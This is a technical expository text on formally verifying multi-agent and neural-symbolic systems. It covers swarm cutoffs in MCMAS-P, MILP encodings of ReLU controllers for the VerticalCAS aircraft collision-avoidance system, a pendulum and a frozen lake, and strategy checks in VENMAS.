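The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round at the edges. The sensor range is one square, and α is 2. All robots start in the same square and pick a direction. In each cycle, every robot moves one square and reports its position to the environment, which tells it whether it is connected. The requirement for every robot i is

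K_i GF con_i,

which means "robot i knows that it will be connected infinitely often".

The tool first builds an abstract system that contains robot 1 in full but represents all the others by the set of local states that at least one of them occupies. There are finitely many such sets, however large the swarm. When a robot leaves a state, the state may now be empty or still contain another robot, and the abstract system allows for both cases. If the formula is true in the abstract system, it is true for every swarm of two or more robots.

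If the property is false in the abstract system, the result is inconclusive, because that system may contain runs that no actual swarm could produce. The tool then searches for a number c such that c robots can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the abstract system with c − 1 concrete robots. It also checks that additional robots could never block an action that all agents must perform together. Any such c is a cutoff, and MCMAS then checks every swarm size up to c, but the search for c may never end.

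For the alpha algorithm, the formula was false in the abstract system, and the tool found a cutoff of 3 in about nine minutes. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds. The formula is false for one robot, true for two and false for three. Because the cutoff is 3, it is also false for every larger swarm. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and the check for seven timed out.

Other researchers had already found the fault with three robots. Two of them set off east and the third goes west. After one step the third robot is two squares away from the others and out of range, so it turns round and follows them at the same speed, always two squares behind. The cutoff adds that more robots do not solve the problem. This can be confirmed by hand, since in a swarm of any size one robot can go west while all the others go east. Two robots avoid the problem because both lose contact,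 turn round and meet again. (With α = 2, the printed definition requires two neighbours, so two robots could never be connected. The model presumably counts the robot itself.)

The knowledge operator makes no difference to this formula. If robot i is connected infinitely often on every run from the start, the same is true from every reachable state, so the robot knows it. The K in the train formula is redundant too, for the same reason as in the positive part of the submarine's diagnosis formula. The logic in both cutoff papers allows negation only in front of basic propositions, so it cannot express that an agent does not know something (¬K_i p), and these methods cannot check whether the anonymity formula holds for every number of dining cryptographers.

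The model also has no probabilities. If ten robots each choose one of four directions at random, the chance that nine go one way and the tenth goes the opposite way is about 1 in 26,000. Other runs that violate the formula may be more likely, but the check does not measure how likely they are. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab offers separate tools for probabilistic systems.

### Emergent behaviour

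Some behaviour appears only once a swarm is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define an emergence threshold as a number t such that the formula describing the behaviour is true for every swarm of t or more robots. Their procedure applies to swarms whose robots all act at the same time. It uses the abstract system and the nesting of temporal operators in the formula to compute a size at and above which the formula is either true for all swarms or false for all swarms. One check at that size then decides whether the behaviour emerges. The procedure always terminates, and its logic allows negated knowledge.

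They apply it to the beta algorithm, in which a robot turns back if it loses a neighbour that too few of its other neighbours can still detect. The requirement is that every robot knows it will eventually become and stay connected to every other robot. The computed size is 16 robots, and they conclude that stable clusters do not emerge. However, the paper says only that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, and gives no run time. The alpha model timed out at seven robots, so it is unclear whether anybody ran this check.

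### Three tools

The Imperial group has released three extensions of MCMAS for such problems and calls all of them experimental. MCMAS-P implements the cutoff procedures. The user describes the template and the environment in an extended version of ISPL. The tool then looks for a cutoff and calls MCMAS to check the concrete systems.

MCMAS-S checks security protocols with an unlimited number of sessions, whereas the compiler for authentication protocols described earlier could check only a few sessions at a time. It represents sessions as copies of templates and assumes an intruder who controls the network but cannot break encryption. Because the general problem is undecidable, MCMAS-S cannot give an answer for every protocol.

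In MCMAS-P the number of agents is arbitrary but fixed during a run, while MCMAS-OP lets agents join and leave. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) give each new agent a fresh identity and add a proposition alv_i, which is true while agent i is present. A run may involve any finite number of agents. Verifying these open systems is also undecidable, because agents that join and leave can act as the counters of a simple computer. MCMAS-OP has a complete procedure for one class of open systems and a partial one for another.

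Openness can also change the meaning of familiar formulas. One example in the paper concerns drones that should form a pattern:

AG(alv_i → K_i AF in_position_i).

Under the paper's definitions, an agent may leave at any time, and in_position_i is false once drone i has left. A drone that leaves early therefore makes the formula false, whatever the others do. A designer who does not mind drones leaving can write AF(in_position_i ∨ ¬alv_i) instead.

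The group has also combined cutoffs with the fault injection used for the submarine. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio inject faults into the template. Later work computes the largest ratio of faulty to healthy agents that a system can tolerate.

### How far real swarms meet the conditions

Robots in a swarm often run the same software, as the template requires, and later versions of the method allow several templates for robots with different roles. The conditions on how agents interact are harder to meet. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their conditions cover "only a small fraction" of possible swarms.

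The arena is also restricted to a fixed, finite number of squares, and any number of robots can share one. The method cannot handle collision avoidance, because if each square held only one robot, a 5 × 5 grid would be full at 25. The result for a thousand robots therefore assumes that they share 25 squares. The model leaves out drift, sensor errors and the small differences in speed between real robots. The stray robot is still a useful finding, since engineers can try to reproduce it with real robots. A positive result would be harder to rely on, because it would depend on all these simplifications.

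### Neural agents in unbounded number

In 2023, Kouvaros listed systems with an unbounded number of neural agents as future work. A year later, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, presented a method for verifying such systems when the agents perceive through a neural network and choose actions by symbolic rules. Agents can observe which actions occurred, but not who performed them or how many agents did. A single "zero-one agent" can therefore represent all the agents that the formula does not mention, by recording which local states at least one of them occupies.

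For a formula about all paths and m agents, the method checks the abstract system and the concrete system with exactly m agents. For a formula about some path, it finds the smallest concrete system that can reproduce the abstract one for the required number of steps, then checks the concrete systems of every size from m up to that size.

The test case is a game in which a colony needs a guard at every step. An agent loses 2 points of health by guarding and regains 1 by resting if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. Agents start with 3 points, can have at most 4, and die at 0. A network with two hidden layers of four ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for input z, takes an agent's health and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

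The first formula requires some path on which two given agents are alive after k steps. Two agents are enough for k = 2, but the colony needs at least three for k = 3, 4 or 5. Checking three agents for five steps took 133 seconds, and checking six for four steps ran for more than an hour. The threshold follows from the rules of the game, because two agents who take turns guarding both have 2 points after two steps, and whoever guards next dies. Three agents can take turns indefinitely, provided that the network makes them volunteer at 3 and 4 points. The method cannot prove this, because its formulas cover only a fixed number of steps.

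The second formula requires the agents to survive on every path. It is false after one step, since they may all rest and lose their 3 points. Dead agents stay dead, so the formula is also false for all later steps, including the two cases in which the checker timed out.

The network contributes little to these results. Health has only five possible values, so a five-entry table could replace the network. The logic is also much weaker than the one for symbolic swarms, with no negation and no operators for knowledge or strategy. The first formula means only that three agents survive if they happen to make the right choices, not that they can ensure their survival. Expressing the stronger claim would require a strategy operator, which Kouvaros and colleagues leave to future work.

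## One aircraft with a neural collision-avoidance system

VerticalCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Unlike the network in the colony game, its network can't be replaced by a short table, because its inputs are real numbers. The Imperial group took the scenario from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), whose aircraft example is inspired by ACAS X, a next-generation collision-avoidance system.

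The method behind MCMAS fails here because its computations are certain to end only if there are finitely many states, and altitude and climb rate vary continuously. Rounding altitudes to the nearest foot would make the model finite, but a network can change its advice between two neighbouring values, and the rounded model would miss that change.

The other reason is that nobody wrote the decision rule. An ISPL protocol is a list of conditions that a person can read, while VerticalCAS computes its advice from about 17,500 numbers set by training. Engineers usually evaluate such networks on test data, which gives statistical evidence at most.

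### The networks and the pilot

The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship. The other is the intruder, which flies level. A near mid-air collision means that they are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft apart horizontally. Four values describe an encounter:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet;
- v, the ownship's climb rate, in feet per second;
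- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation;
- the previous advisory.

There are nine advisories, including "clear of conflict", "do not descend" and "climb at least 1,500". (The Imperial papers give these rates in feet per second, but the unit is presumably feet per minute, since 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound.) VerticalCAS has nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The network for the previous advisory takes h, v and τ and scores each possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues equip both aircraft with a collision-avoidance system and use larger networks, with four inputs and seven hidden layers of 45 units.

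The system issues an advisory every second, and the pilot responds with an acceleration a. The next state is then

h′ = h − v − a/2,  v′ = v + a,  τ′ = τ − 1.

If the climb rate already complies with the advisory, a is 0. Otherwise the pilot may choose any acceleration in an acceptable range, which for "do not descend" is between g/4 and g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². The model includes only three evenly spaced values from this range, so a result covers a pilot who switches among those three but not one who chooses a value in between.

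### A ReLU unit as linear constraints

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) presented the group's first method for closed-loop systems, in which a neural agent and its environment act on each other over many steps. The method turns the question "can the system reach a bad state in n steps?" into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution describes a run that ends in a bad state, and if there is no solution, there is no such run.

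A ReLU unit is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a binary variable can select between them. Suppose the state x is between 0 and 1, the agent has a single unit y = max(0, 2x − 1), and the next state is x − y. Since 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the constraints for the unit are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ 2x − 1,  y ≤ δ,  y ≤ 2x − δ,

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ = 0, then y must be 0, and the second constraint requires x ≤ 0.5. If δ = 1, then y must equal 2x − 1, and the first constraint requires x ≥ 0.5. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly.

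To check whether the next state can be 0.6 or more, we add the constraint x − y ≥ 0.6. If δ = 0, the next state is x, which is at most 0.5. If δ = 1, it is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The program therefore has no solution, so the next state is always below 0.6.

That answer alone does not prove the stronger property that the next state is at most 0.5, but the two cases do. A MILP solver cannot check the stronger property directly, because its negation, x − y > 0.5, is a strict inequality, which such solvers do not support. Replacing it with x − y ≥ 0.5 gives a program that has a solution, at x = 0.5. In later work, the Imperial group therefore writes requirements with strict inequalities, whose negations are not strict.

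A full network needs one binary variable for each unit that could be on or off. To cover several steps, the tool makes a copy of the constraints for each step and sets each step's output equal to the next step's input.

The constraints also need lower and upper bounds for each unit's input (−1 and 1 in the example), and solving time depends heavily on how tight these bounds are. The next state, x′, lies between 0 and 0.5, but if we ignore the connection between x and y and subtract one range from the other, we get a range of −1 to 1. With the true range, the unit's input in the second step, 2x′ − 1, is never positive, so the unit is off and needs no binary variable. If we use the loose range instead, the solver has to consider the unit both on and off, and the ranges can become looser with every step.

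### A pendulum and its approximation

Akintunde and colleagues first tried the method on an agent trained to keep a pendulum upright by applying a torque. The pendulum's motion depends on a sine, which is not piecewise linear, so they trained more ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine and verified the agent together with these approximations. One step produced 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and the solver took about 50 milliseconds.

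One test checks whether a pendulum that leans left and is moving further left can reach an angular velocity of −0.20 after one step. It can do so from an angle of −0.049 and a velocity of −0.165, where the agent applies a torque of −0.018, a slight push in the wrong direction. This angle is outside the printed range of starting angles, so one of the two is presumably a misprint. The mirror-image test on the right found no such case, so the agent had learned to behave differently on the two sides.

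The approximation changes the new velocity slightly, from −0.204 under the original equations to −0.200 in the verified model. Both values reach the limit, so this fault is real. A finding of no fault is less certain to hold under the original equations, because a pendulum that stays just within a limit in the model might cross it under those equations. Such errors matter more over many steps, as Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge. They ran up to eight steps, and the slowest check took 150 seconds. The VerticalCAS model avoids the approximation error because its equations of motion are linear.

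### Branching futures

The pendulum has only one possible future from each starting state, as did the systems in the group's 2019 extension of the method to recurrent networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) allows several possible next states, as when a pilot chooses an acceleration. It expresses requirements in a bounded version of CTL, whose basic operators are AXᵏ, "on every path, after exactly k steps", and EXᵏ, "on some path, after exactly k steps". Bounded forms of the other CTL operators are combinations of these two. For example, AGᵏ safe is short for AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe.

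To test whether AXᵏ safe is true, the tool looks for a path that is unsafe after k steps, using one of two procedures. The monolithic procedure puts all of the pilot's options into a single MILP, with extra binary variables to choose among them. The compositional procedure writes a separate MILP for each sequence of choices. With three accelerations, that makes 729 programs for six steps and 59,049 for ten. Each program is smaller than the monolithic one, and the tool can solve them in sequence or in parallel. It stops as soon as one of them has a solution, because one unsafe path makes the formula false.

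The model uses three fixed accelerations because the general method requires a finite number of next states. This restriction seems avoidable for a requirement about all paths. The acceleration enters the equations of motion linearly, so a solver searching for one unsafe path could treat it as another real-valued unknown and cover the whole range of accelerations.

### Why the number of steps is fixed

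An engineer would rather prove AG safe, meaning that the system is always safe, than prove safety for ten steps. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), the extended journal version, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural agent and its environment will ever reach a given set of states. The proof simulates a Turing machine, as Dima and Ţiplea's proof about strategies does, but it stores the machine's tape in the digits of real numbers.

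Suppose the cells to the right of the machine's head contain 1 and then 2, followed by blanks. The state represents them as the number 0.12. To move the head right, the system multiplies this by 10 to get 1.2. The whole part, 1, is the symbol now under the head, and 0.2 represents the rest of the tape on that side. If the machine has just written a 2 and the number for the left side was 0.1, that number becomes (2 + 0.1)/10 = 0.21. Since only the digits 0, 1 and 2 occur, the possible values have gaps between them, which allow a small ReLU network to compute the whole part exactly. The system reaches a certain set of states if and only if the machine halts.

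This proof needs only one agent that sees the whole state, and either the network or the environment can do the arithmetic. It also requires numbers with unlimited precision. Software that uses 64-bit numbers has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle for the program on the aircraft, but there are far too many states to search.

For some systems, a property can still be proved for every future step. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues described a procedure that computes the states reachable within one step, then two, then three and so on, and ends if the set stops growing. It works for the earlier example. The first step takes every x between 0 and 1 to a value between 0 and 0.5, and later steps leave that value unchanged, so the state stays at or below 0.5 from the first step onward. For other systems, the set may keep growing forever, and the procedure then gives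 no answer.

With a fixed number of steps, the problem is always decidable. Checking AGᵏ safe is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed violation, which consists of a starting state and a path, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. Formulas that alternate between "every path" and "some path" can be harder. Akintunde and colleagues show that checking formulas of the full bounded logic is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a proof of at most exponential length. They leave the exact complexity open.

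The bounded logic can express "within ten steps" but not "eventually" or "forever", and it has no operators for knowledge or strategy. The neural agent has no memory and observes everything its protocol depends on, so no facts in this model are hidden from it.

### Slipping on a frozen lake

The 2021 paper adds a second test, in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice. It starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the other two corners are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or in either direction at right angles to it. Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units for this task.

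The experiments covered two formulas over k steps, for k up to ten. The first, that the agent avoids the holes on every path, was true each time. The compositional procedure took about 111 seconds for ten steps, while the monolithic one took 3,476 seconds for eight and exceeded the one-hour limit for nine and ten. The second formula also required the agent to be at the goal after exactly k steps, and it was always false. The compositional procedure found a counterexample in less than half a second each time.

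No agent could guarantee reaching the goal, because whatever direction it chooses in the starting corner, it may slip against the edge of the grid and stay where it is, and this can happen at every step. The second result therefore does not mean that the network is badly trained.

The first result is weaker than it could be because the lake has only nine squares. An engineer could run the network once for each square, write the nine answers into an ISPL protocol and check AG ¬hole with MCMAS. That check would cover any number of steps. The test is useful for comparing the two procedures, though neither is necessary for a problem this small.

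### What the VerticalCAS checks found

The VerticalCAS tests start with the intruder between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and τ is 25 seconds. The formula

AXᵏ (h > 100 ∨ h < −100)

means that after k steps the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart vertically, whatever accelerations the pilot has chosen.

In the 2020 tests, which covered up to six steps, the formula was true throughout for a descent rate of 19.5 ft/s. At 28.5 ft/s the ownship could be in the unsafe band at four of the six steps. The equations of motion make it easy to see where these violations come from. If the system advises climbing every time and the pilot always uses the weakest permitted acceleration, g/4, the unsafe steps are:

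| Initial descent rate | Steps at which the separation can be 100 ft or less |
|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | none |
| 22.5 ft/s | 3 |
| 25.5 ft/s | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 28.5 ft/s | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

At 22.5 ft/s, the tool's counterexample ends with the intruder 97.7 ft below the ownship. VerticalCAS had advised a climb at all three steps, but the ownship did not stop descending soon enough. The separation would have been at least 109.8 ft if the pilot had accelerated at g/3 each time, so the violation depends on the pilot as well as the network.

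None of these violations is a near mid-air collision. After three steps, the aircraft still have 22 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The longest checks, in 2021, covered ten steps, which leaves 15 seconds. If the formula is false, the ownship can come too close vertically while the intruder is still far away horizontally, and it may recover in time. Even a true formula does not rule out a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft pass each other after the last step checked. Checking whether they pass safely, which is the most important safety question, would take at least 25 steps, and 25 steps with three choices each give about 8.5 × 10¹¹ sequences.

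The running times changed dramatically between the two papers. These are the times for six steps and an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, where the formula is true:

| Procedure | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | more than 2 hours | 0.18 s |
| Compositional, sequential | 2,174 s | 1.63 s |
| Compositional, parallel | 797 s | 1.67 s |

Most of the improvement probably comes from tighter bounds, although the computer and the solver were also slightly newer in 2021. When the bounds determine which advisory comes next, the tool can leave out the other eight networks. Tighter bounds also changed which procedure was fastest. Akintunde and colleagues found the parallel procedure fastest overall in 2020, but the monolithic one was usually fastest in 2021.

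The hard cases were still slow to check in 2021. For ten steps, the monolithic procedure took 0.48 seconds at 19.5 ft/s but 1,761 seconds at 40 ft/s, and no procedure finished within an hour at 43.5 ft/s. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that several of the difficult starting states lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Uncertainty about the next advisory loosens the bounds there, which gives the solver more cases to consider.

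### What a solver's answer proves

Akintunde and colleagues prove that their procedures are sound and complete, meaning the procedures neither miss violations nor report false ones. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Gurobi, the solver they used, works with rounded numbers and allows constraints to be off by up to 10⁻⁶.

A small error in one variable can allow a larger error in another. Suppose the upper bound on a unit's input is 10,000, so one of its constraints is y ≤ 10,000δ. If a solver treats δ = 0.000001 as zero, y can be 0.01 when it should be 0. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute.

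Julian and Kochenderfer encountered a related numerical error. They divided the state space of a simple control problem into 341,523 cells and used Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, to find which actions the network could choose in each cell. Reluplex reported three actions that the network chooses just outside the cells but not inside them. They removed these errors by reducing the tolerance at the cell boundaries.

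An engineer can catch a false alarm by replaying the counterexample. The three-step VerticalCAS run starts at h = −129 and v = −22.5, with an acceleration of 8.05 ft/s² at every step. The equations give a final h of −97.725, which matches the value printed in 2021. The 2020 version gives −97.719, which is slightly outside the range the equations can produce from the permitted starting states, but the difference is too small to affect the verdict.

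If a solver wrongly reports that there is no solution, there is no run to replay, but checking a slightly stronger requirement, such as 101 ft instead of 100, gives some protection. In the table of unsafe steps, the closest safe case is at 22.5 ft/s after two steps, where the separation can fall to 100.1 ft. That 0.1 ft margin is 100,000 times the solver's tolerance, so a rounding error is unlikely to have changed the verdict. A fully rigorous proof would have to account for rounding both in the solver and in the aircraft's computer when it evaluates the network.

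### Approximate methods for longer runs

Julian and Kochenderfer give up exactness to cover more steps. Their method divides the state space into cells and finds every action the network might choose somewhere in each cell. It then assumes any of these actions is possible from any point in the cell, marks every cell the system could enter next, and repeats the process. The marked cells include every state the system can reach, and usually some it cannot. The system is therefore safe if no marked cell is unsafe, but otherwise the result is inconclusive, as with the abstract systems for robot swarms.

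One test of the method used a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Its network has five hidden layers of 30 units. The method started with every cell marked and narrowed the set of marked cells until only the goal remained, which proves that the car reaches the top from any starting state. The proof allows for errors in the modelled dynamics, and it still held when a disturbance of up to a quarter of the engine's full force could act on the car at each step. The number of steps did not have to be chosen in advance.

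The amount of computation depends on the number of cells, which can grow very quickly with the number of variables. The car has only two variables, position and velocity. The method also depends on a fast way to analyse the network in each cell. ReluVal, a tool that computes bounds on a network's outputs, took 73 seconds for all the cells, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Testing 100 random points per cell took 173 seconds and missed one possible action.

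### Verifying one network is a different problem

Reluplex and ReluVal analyse a network by itself. Many such tools check robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the output in an unwanted way. For VerticalCAS, a robustness check could show that the advisory stays the same if the measured altitude is off by a foot. This would not show that the flight is safe, because a network that always advised descending would also pass the check. A network can also safely change its advice at an altitude where either advisory leads to a safe path. Closed-loop safety depends on the sequence of advisories, the pilot's responses and the motion of the aircraft.

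Verifying even a single ReLU network is NP-complete. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues compared NSVerify, the tool they had built for the pendulum, with four other programs on 81 true properties of single networks. With a limit of two hours per property, the most successful program proved 69% of them and NSVerify proved 63%. In a closed-loop check, the solver must analyse a network again at every step, and an error in the bounds on one step's output carries over to the next step's input. The networks for VerticalCAS, the frozen lake and the car are tiny by modern standards, with 64 to 150 hidden units each.

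## Two aircraft with neural collision avoidance: strategy and knowledge

In the VerticalCAS tests so far, only the ownship carried the system, and the intruder flew level. If both aircraft carry it, the outcome depends on two pilots, and an engineer may want to know what one of them can achieve whatever the other does. To address this question, Akintunde and colleagues' 2020 paper on strategic abilities introduced a new kind of model, a logic with strategy operators, and a tool called VENMAS. The logic has no knowledge operator, although the model contains everything needed to define one.

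### Neural interpreted systems

A neural interpreted system is an interpreted system whose agents perceive through a neural network and choose actions by symbolic rules. The environment's state can be a tuple of real numbers, such as altitudes and speeds. An agent's local state consists of a private state and a percept, which is the latest output of its network. The protocol takes both parts and returns the permitted actions. The colony game of Kouvaros and colleagues has agents of this kind.

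One step has three stages:

1. Every agent, including the environment, chooses an action that its protocol permits.
2. The actions together determine each agent's new private state and the environment's new state.
3. Each agent's network takes the new environment state and the agent's updated local state, and computes a new percept.

A pilot's private state is the climb rate, and its percept is the advisory. Suppose the ownship is descending at 5 ft/s, the intruder is 90 ft above it and climbing at 5 ft/s, and both have the advisory "clear of conflict". If neither pilot accelerates, the climb rates stay the same and the separation grows to 100 ft. The networks then compute new advisories, which the pilots follow in the next step.

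This design suits a self-driving car in which a network interprets camera images and a conventional program steers. It suits VerticalCAS less well, because the network already recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot's rules only determine the acceleration. All the functions must be piecewise linear so that a MILP can encode them. Other functions must be approximated, with the same risk of error as for the pendulum.

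### Two pilots and two formulas

The environment's state consists of the intruder's relative altitude h, the two climb rates, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At each step,

h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − (a_own − a_int)/2.

Both aircraft use the same nine networks. The intruder's system reverses the sign of h and swaps the climb rates. A pilot whose climb rate complies with the advisory does not accelerate. Otherwise, the pilot chooses between two accelerations. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 ft/s².

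The formulas belong to a bounded version of ATL*. It has basic propositions, "and", "or", and two strategy operators:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ Xᵏ φ means that group Γ can bring about φ at the k-th step, whatever the others do.
- ⟦Γ⟧ Xᵏ φ means that group Γ cannot prevent φ at the k-th step.

The number of steps is fixed because, as Akintunde and colleagues proved, no algorithm can decide the unbounded question even for a single neural agent. The tests use two formulas:

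⟨⟨own⟩⟩ Xᵏ safe

⟦int⟧ Xᵏ safe

Here "safe" means that the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart vertically. According to the first formula, the ownship has a strategy to be safe after k steps. According to the second, the intruder has no strategy to prevent this.

The two formulas differ in which aircraft chooses first. In the first, the ownship must choose one acceleration that works against both of the intruder's options. In the second, it may choose a different acceleration for each option. The first formula therefore implies the second, but not vice versa. Similarly, player 2 in rock-paper-scissors can be sure of avoiding defeat only by choosing after player 1.

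### One program or many

Like the earlier tools, VENMAS searches for a violation, but a single path is no longer enough to show that a strategy formula fails. To refute the first formula for one step, the tool must find a starting state where each of the ownship's two accelerations has a reply that ends in an unsafe state.

The monolithic procedure encodes the verification problem as a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The constraints for both of the ownship's accelerations must hold at the same time, and binary variables select the intruder's reply to each. At five steps, the program contains 124 copies of the constraints for one step, each including both aircraft's neural networks.

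The compositional procedure writes a separate MILP for each combination of replies. With two accelerations per pilot, the number of programs grows as follows:

| Steps | To refute ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ Xᵏ safe | To refute ⟦int⟧ Xᵏ safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 32,768 |

The second formula needs fewer programs because a single acceleration by the intruder refutes it if both of the ownship's responses end badly.

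If the formula is false, the compositional procedure can stop at the first program that has a solution. If the formula is true, it must solve every program, whereas the monolithic procedure may need very little time when the bounds on the networks' units are tight. Akintunde and colleagues give these as the probable reasons for their timings and leave open which procedure is better in general.

The known bounds on worst-case complexity are the same as for bounded CTL. Adding agents may still change the complexity, because nobody has shown that checking safety on every path remains coNP-complete when the number of agents is part of the input.

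### What VENMAS found

In every test, the ownship starts by descending at 5 ft/s and the intruder by climbing at 5 ft/s, with τ at 25 seconds and both advisories "clear of conflict". The intruder's relative altitude is within 2 ft of −30, 10, 50 or 90 ft. At the three positive values, the intruder is above the ownship and the aircraft are moving apart. At −30 ft, the intruder is below the ownship, so the aircraft will pass through the same altitude unless one of them changes course.

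Akintunde and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per check. The monolithic procedure took these times, in seconds, for the first formula:

| Steps | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | timeout | timeout | 3.20 | 3.40 |
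| 5 | timeout | timeout | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The times for the second formula were similar, except that −30 ft took 907 seconds at three steps. Neither compositional procedure finished four steps for any separation. At three steps their times were:

| Formula and procedure | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨own⟩⟩, sequential | 59 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| ⟨⟨own⟩⟩, parallel | 104 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
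| ⟦int⟧, sequential | 22 | 1,824 | 214 | 310 |
| ⟦int⟧, parallel | 55 | 565 | 69 | 101 |

The number of programs explains most of the timeouts. At 50 ft, 128 programs took 214 seconds in sequence, so 16,384 would take more than seven hours at the same rate.

The paper's table marks false results with grey shading, which is lost in text versions, but most of the results can be worked out from the equations of motion and the running times. Even with the strongest accelerations, aircraft that start about 50 ft apart are at most 73.7 ft apart after one step. From a starting separation of −30 or 10 ft, they are still within 79 ft of each other after two steps. Both formulas are therefore false in these cases.

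Both formulas are probably true for 90 ft at every step and for 50 ft from the second step onward. At two steps, the sequential procedure took about 42 seconds to check the first formula for each of these separations, but only 1.3 seconds for −30 ft and 3.2 seconds for 10 ft. These times are consistent with the procedure having to solve all 64 programs for the larger separations and finding a violation early for the smaller ones. By the same reasoning, −30 ft is almost certainly still unsafe at three steps. The times aren't enough to determine whether 10 ft is safe at three steps.

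VENMAS completed all five steps only when the aircraft start about 50 or 90 ft apart and are already moving away from each other. It ran out of time at four steps when they start about 10 ft apart or when they have to cross. Its networks have only 315 hidden units each, whereas Kouvaros reports that Venus, the group's tool for single networks, went from handling a few thousand nodes to millions in four years. The branching and the repeated steps are therefore a large part of the difficulty. Like those for one equipped aircraft, these results are also limited because the five steps end 20 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

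### A strategy that includes guessing

The claim that the ownship has a strategy is weaker than it appears, because the pilot's action can depend on the intruder's exact altitude, which is not in the pilot's local state. The paper defines a strategy as a function that assigns a set of actions to each local state, but under its semantics the action taken from that set can differ between global states that share the same local state. A strategy that allows every action in the protocol therefore imposes no restriction. The strategies are non-uniform, as in the default mode of MCMAS.

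The hidden coin problem also arises with aircraft. Suppose both aircraft are level, the advisory is "clear of conflict", and the pilot may accelerate at 3 ft/s² up or down. The intruder stays level, either 99 ft above or 99 ft below. If it is above, descending increases the separation to 100.5 ft and climbing reduces it to 97.5 ft. If it is below, the opposite is true. The pilot's local state is the same in both cases, so no uniform strategy is safe in both, but ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ X safe is true in both.

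Guessing probably matters little in the published tests at 50 and 90 ft. The ownship is below the intruder and descending, so always taking the most downward acceleration available should be enough. A pilot can follow this rule without knowing the separation.

An engineer could test the rule by writing it into the ownship's protocol and checking whether every path is safe after k steps. If so, the rule is a uniform strategy that works; if not, another rule might still work. For five steps, this check would need 32 programs, compared with about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for the original formula, because only the intruder still has a choice.

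As in the default mode of MCMAS, a false result still rules out uniform strategies as well.

### The same aircraft as a probabilistic game

A group centred on the University of Oxford developed a related model, the *neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game*, which also separates neural perception from symbolic action but adds probabilities and rewards. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), Yan, Santos and colleagues allow each agent its own objective and apply the method to the two aircraft.

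In their version, each pilot has a level of trust in the advisories, from 1 to 4. Trust tends to rise when the pilot complies and fall otherwise, and the probability of each change is a parameter. A pilot may ignore an advisory by not accelerating. The method looks for equilibria, in which neither pilot can expect to do better by unilaterally changing strategy.

Under the equilibria, the aircraft reach a safe separation in fewer steps than under the zero-sum strategies, because a zero-sum intruder tries to keep them close together. ATL's "whatever the others do" is just as pessimistic, since it includes an intruder who always chooses the worst permitted acceleration. A false ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ formula therefore does not mean that two pilots who both want to avoid a collision will come too close. The formula ⟨⟨own, int⟩⟩ Xᵏ safe would let them cooperate, but it assumes they coordinate perfectly. An equilibrium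 also gives each pilot a reason to follow the plan.

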